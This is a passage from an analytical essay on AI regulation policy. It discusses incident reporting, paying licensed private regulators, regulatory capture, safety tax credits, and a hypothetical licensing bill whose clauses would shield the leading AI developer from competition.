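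According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), firms that find a violation through systematic auditing, disclose it promptly and correct it can receive a reduced penalty or immunity, except in certain serious or bad-faith cases. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) reports that European aviation law combines a duty to report with non-punitive treatment and the removal of identifying details. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) suggests that AI developers could be required to report incidents while users report voluntarily, and that the government could keep some reports confidential.

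Confidential reports also keep q low, because an incident that only the regulator knows about can't provoke public demand for a licensing law. But confidentiality lowers L too, because customers won't leave a careless developer if they never hear about its failures. A reasonable compromise would be to publicly identify the company when an accident is serious and publish the lessons of smaller incidents without names.

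### Licensed private regulators

Governments may lack the expertise to write good rules or keep them up to date. Clark and Hadfield's *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) proposes that private regulators do more of this work. The government would decide what those regulators must achieve, which distinguishes the proposal from self-regulation.

The government might set a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars and license several private regulators to keep companies within it in different ways. Each car company would have to hire one of these regulators but could switch to another. In Hadfield and Clark's *Regulatory Markets* (2023), the private regulators compete on cost and efficiency, and the government can revoke their licences if they fail to deliver the required results. Such a system could make rules less valuable to the leader, since a small developer could choose a regulator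 whose methods suited it instead of copying the leader's procedures.

How the government pays these regulators matters a great deal. In Bova and colleagues' model, a private regulator can either invest in good tests, which cost it 1 unit per developer and catch 60 percent of unsafe developers, or skip the tests and catch none. Developers see which it has chosen before deciding how safe to be. In the most important case, they are safe only if the regulator has invested.

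The model compares two ways of paying a regulator. "Bounty incentives" pay the regulator only when it catches an unsafe developer. "Vigilant incentives" pay it for every developer it oversees, but the government takes the money back if the regulator misses an unsafe one. The table shows the regulator's profit per developer when the payment is 1.2 units, with a flat payment for comparison.

| Payment scheme | Regulator invests, so developers are safe | Regulator doesn't invest, so developers are unsafe |
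|---|---|---|
| Flat payment | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Bounty | −1 | 0 |
| Vigilant | 0.2 | 0 |

A bounty for catching unsafe developers fails because good tests deter developers from being unsafe, which leaves the regulator with nobody to catch. The regulator then stops investing in tests, and developers become unsafe again. With vigilant incentives, investing is more profitable for the regulator than not investing.

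Even vigilant incentives don't always work. If developers get used to being safe whatever the regulator does, the regulator can drop its tests and still collect 1.2 units, until some developers notice and start taking risks. In the simulations, many but not all regulators invest where safety matters most. The government must also be able to find unsafe developers without the private regulators' help, or it won't know which regulator's payment to take back.

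Bova and colleagues discuss regulatory capture but leave it out of their model. They warn that being first to market may be worth so much that a developer could offer a regulator more than the government pays it. Letting companies choose their regulator can also corrupt it, as the example of credit rating agencies shows. Kalkar and colleagues explain that before the 2008 financial crisis, a bank that couldn't get a top rating from one agency could go to another.

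Regulatory capture could also restore the leader's protection from competition. *Regulatory Markets* warns that a field with only two or three AI companies may not provide enough business for several regulators. A regulator that depended on the leader's business might design its tests around the leader's systems, and rivals would have to adapt to those tests.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests requiring private regulators' staff to sell their investments in the industry, keeping recent industry employees off the regulators' boards, and capping the share of staff with industry experience. Kalkar and colleagues would have the common fund assign evaluators to companies and pay the evaluators for completed work, whatever they found. That would stop companies from shopping for a lenient evaluator, but it would also end the competition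 for clients that regulatory markets depend on.

California has chosen a looser system. The final text of its September 2026 law on private verifiers, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), does not require developers to use one. A developer that does can pay the verifier directly, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result, but a strict verifier could still lose repeat business. The final law also contains no safe harbour. A court can consider an audit but need not treat it as conclusive.

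Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has proposed a regulator modelled on FINRA, the financial industry's own body for overseeing American brokers. Ramzanali and Lenhart reply that FINRA works only because it enforces federal law under a government agency's supervision.

### Rewarding safety advances

Governments can also reward firms for safety before anything goes wrong. *Catalytic Regulation* (Arbel, 2026) proposes tax credits for safety research and for customers who buy certified AI systems, along with preference in government contracts and a presidential medal. Arbel points to Volvo as a model, which shared its three-point seat belt with other carmakers in 1959 and built a reputation for safety.

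In the worked example, a tax credit covering half of all spending on care would raise the leader's spending from $139 million back to $208 million, even though the leader would still expect to gain from an accident. The credit would cost taxpayers $104 million per release. A credit for research alone would probably have less effect, because care also includes routine monitoring and delays.

Firms might claim the credit for ordinary product research. Arbel concedes that scores on many safety measures rise with a model's general ability, and proposes audits. Arbel also argues that developers already have strong reasons to invest in more capable models, so diverting modest safety subsidies into that work would make little sense. But a firm could collect the credit without diverting anything, by relabeling research it was already doing.

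Some of these rewards could also protect the leader. If certification were slow or expensive, a 10 percent tax credit for buyers of certified systems would give the first certified developer a price advantage. Arbel's patent proposal would instead help competitors, by making firms license patented safety methods to them on fair terms for a modest royalty. In the worked example, the leader would gain from sharing its testing method with its rival if the royalty were more than $20 million.

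### A licensing bill, clause by clause

Suppose the leader's model has caused the $10 billion accident in the worked example, and legislators respond with the bill below. The bill and the values are invented. The values add up to the leader's $4 billion gain.

| Clause | Whom it excludes | Whom it burdens | Value to the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Every AI model needs a licence, and the applicant pays $5 million for testing | Start-ups that can't raise the money | Small developers most | $0.3 billion |
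| 2. Applicants must have followed the leader's testing procedures for a year | All newcomers | Rivals with other procedures | $1.5 billion |
| 3. Models already on sale need no licence for three years | Nobody directly | Newcomers, whose products all need testing | $1.2 billion |
| 4. Developers must be able to withdraw a model within a day | Open-weight developers | Businesses that rely on open-weight models | $1 billion |
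| 5. Established developers hold three of the licensing board's five seats | Anyone they vote to reject | All applicants | $0.5 billion |
| 6. The firm responsible for the accident pays a $10 million fine | Nobody | The leader, barely | Almost nothing |
| 7. Licence holders must employ compliance staff and file reports | Nobody large | All licence holders | −$0.5 billion |

Most of the leader's gain comes from clauses that do little for safety. Clause 3 even exempts the model that caused the accident. Legislators could remove the gain from clause 1 by licensing only models that could do severe harm and paying for the tests through a levy on revenue. Clause 2 could allow any procedure that achieved a published result, though testers would need longer to assess unfamiliar methods. Clause 3 could set one deadline for all models, and clause 5 could keep anyone with a financial interest in a developer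 off the board.

Clause 4 is harder to fix because it protects the public from dangerous open-weight models and also protects the leader from cheap competition. If it applied only to models that testers found capable of severe harm, it would spare most open-weight developers, but it might still be worth $500 million to the leader.

Clause 6 could replace the fine with an outside audit at the leader's expense and a two-month halt to its new releases, which together would cost it $1 billion. Clause 7 would stay as it is. The revised bill would cost the leader $1 billion overall instead of earning it $4 billion. If an accident still raised the bill's chance of passing by 50 percentage points, the leader would spend $220 million on care instead of $139 million.

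The revised bill will raise the leader's safety budget only if the leader expects it when setting that budget. If the leader thinks legislators will hurriedly write something like the first version after an accident, it will still spend $139 million. Publishing the revised bill in advance would help. Passing it would help more, because the audit and halt would then be certain to follow any serious accident, and the leader would spend $230 million.
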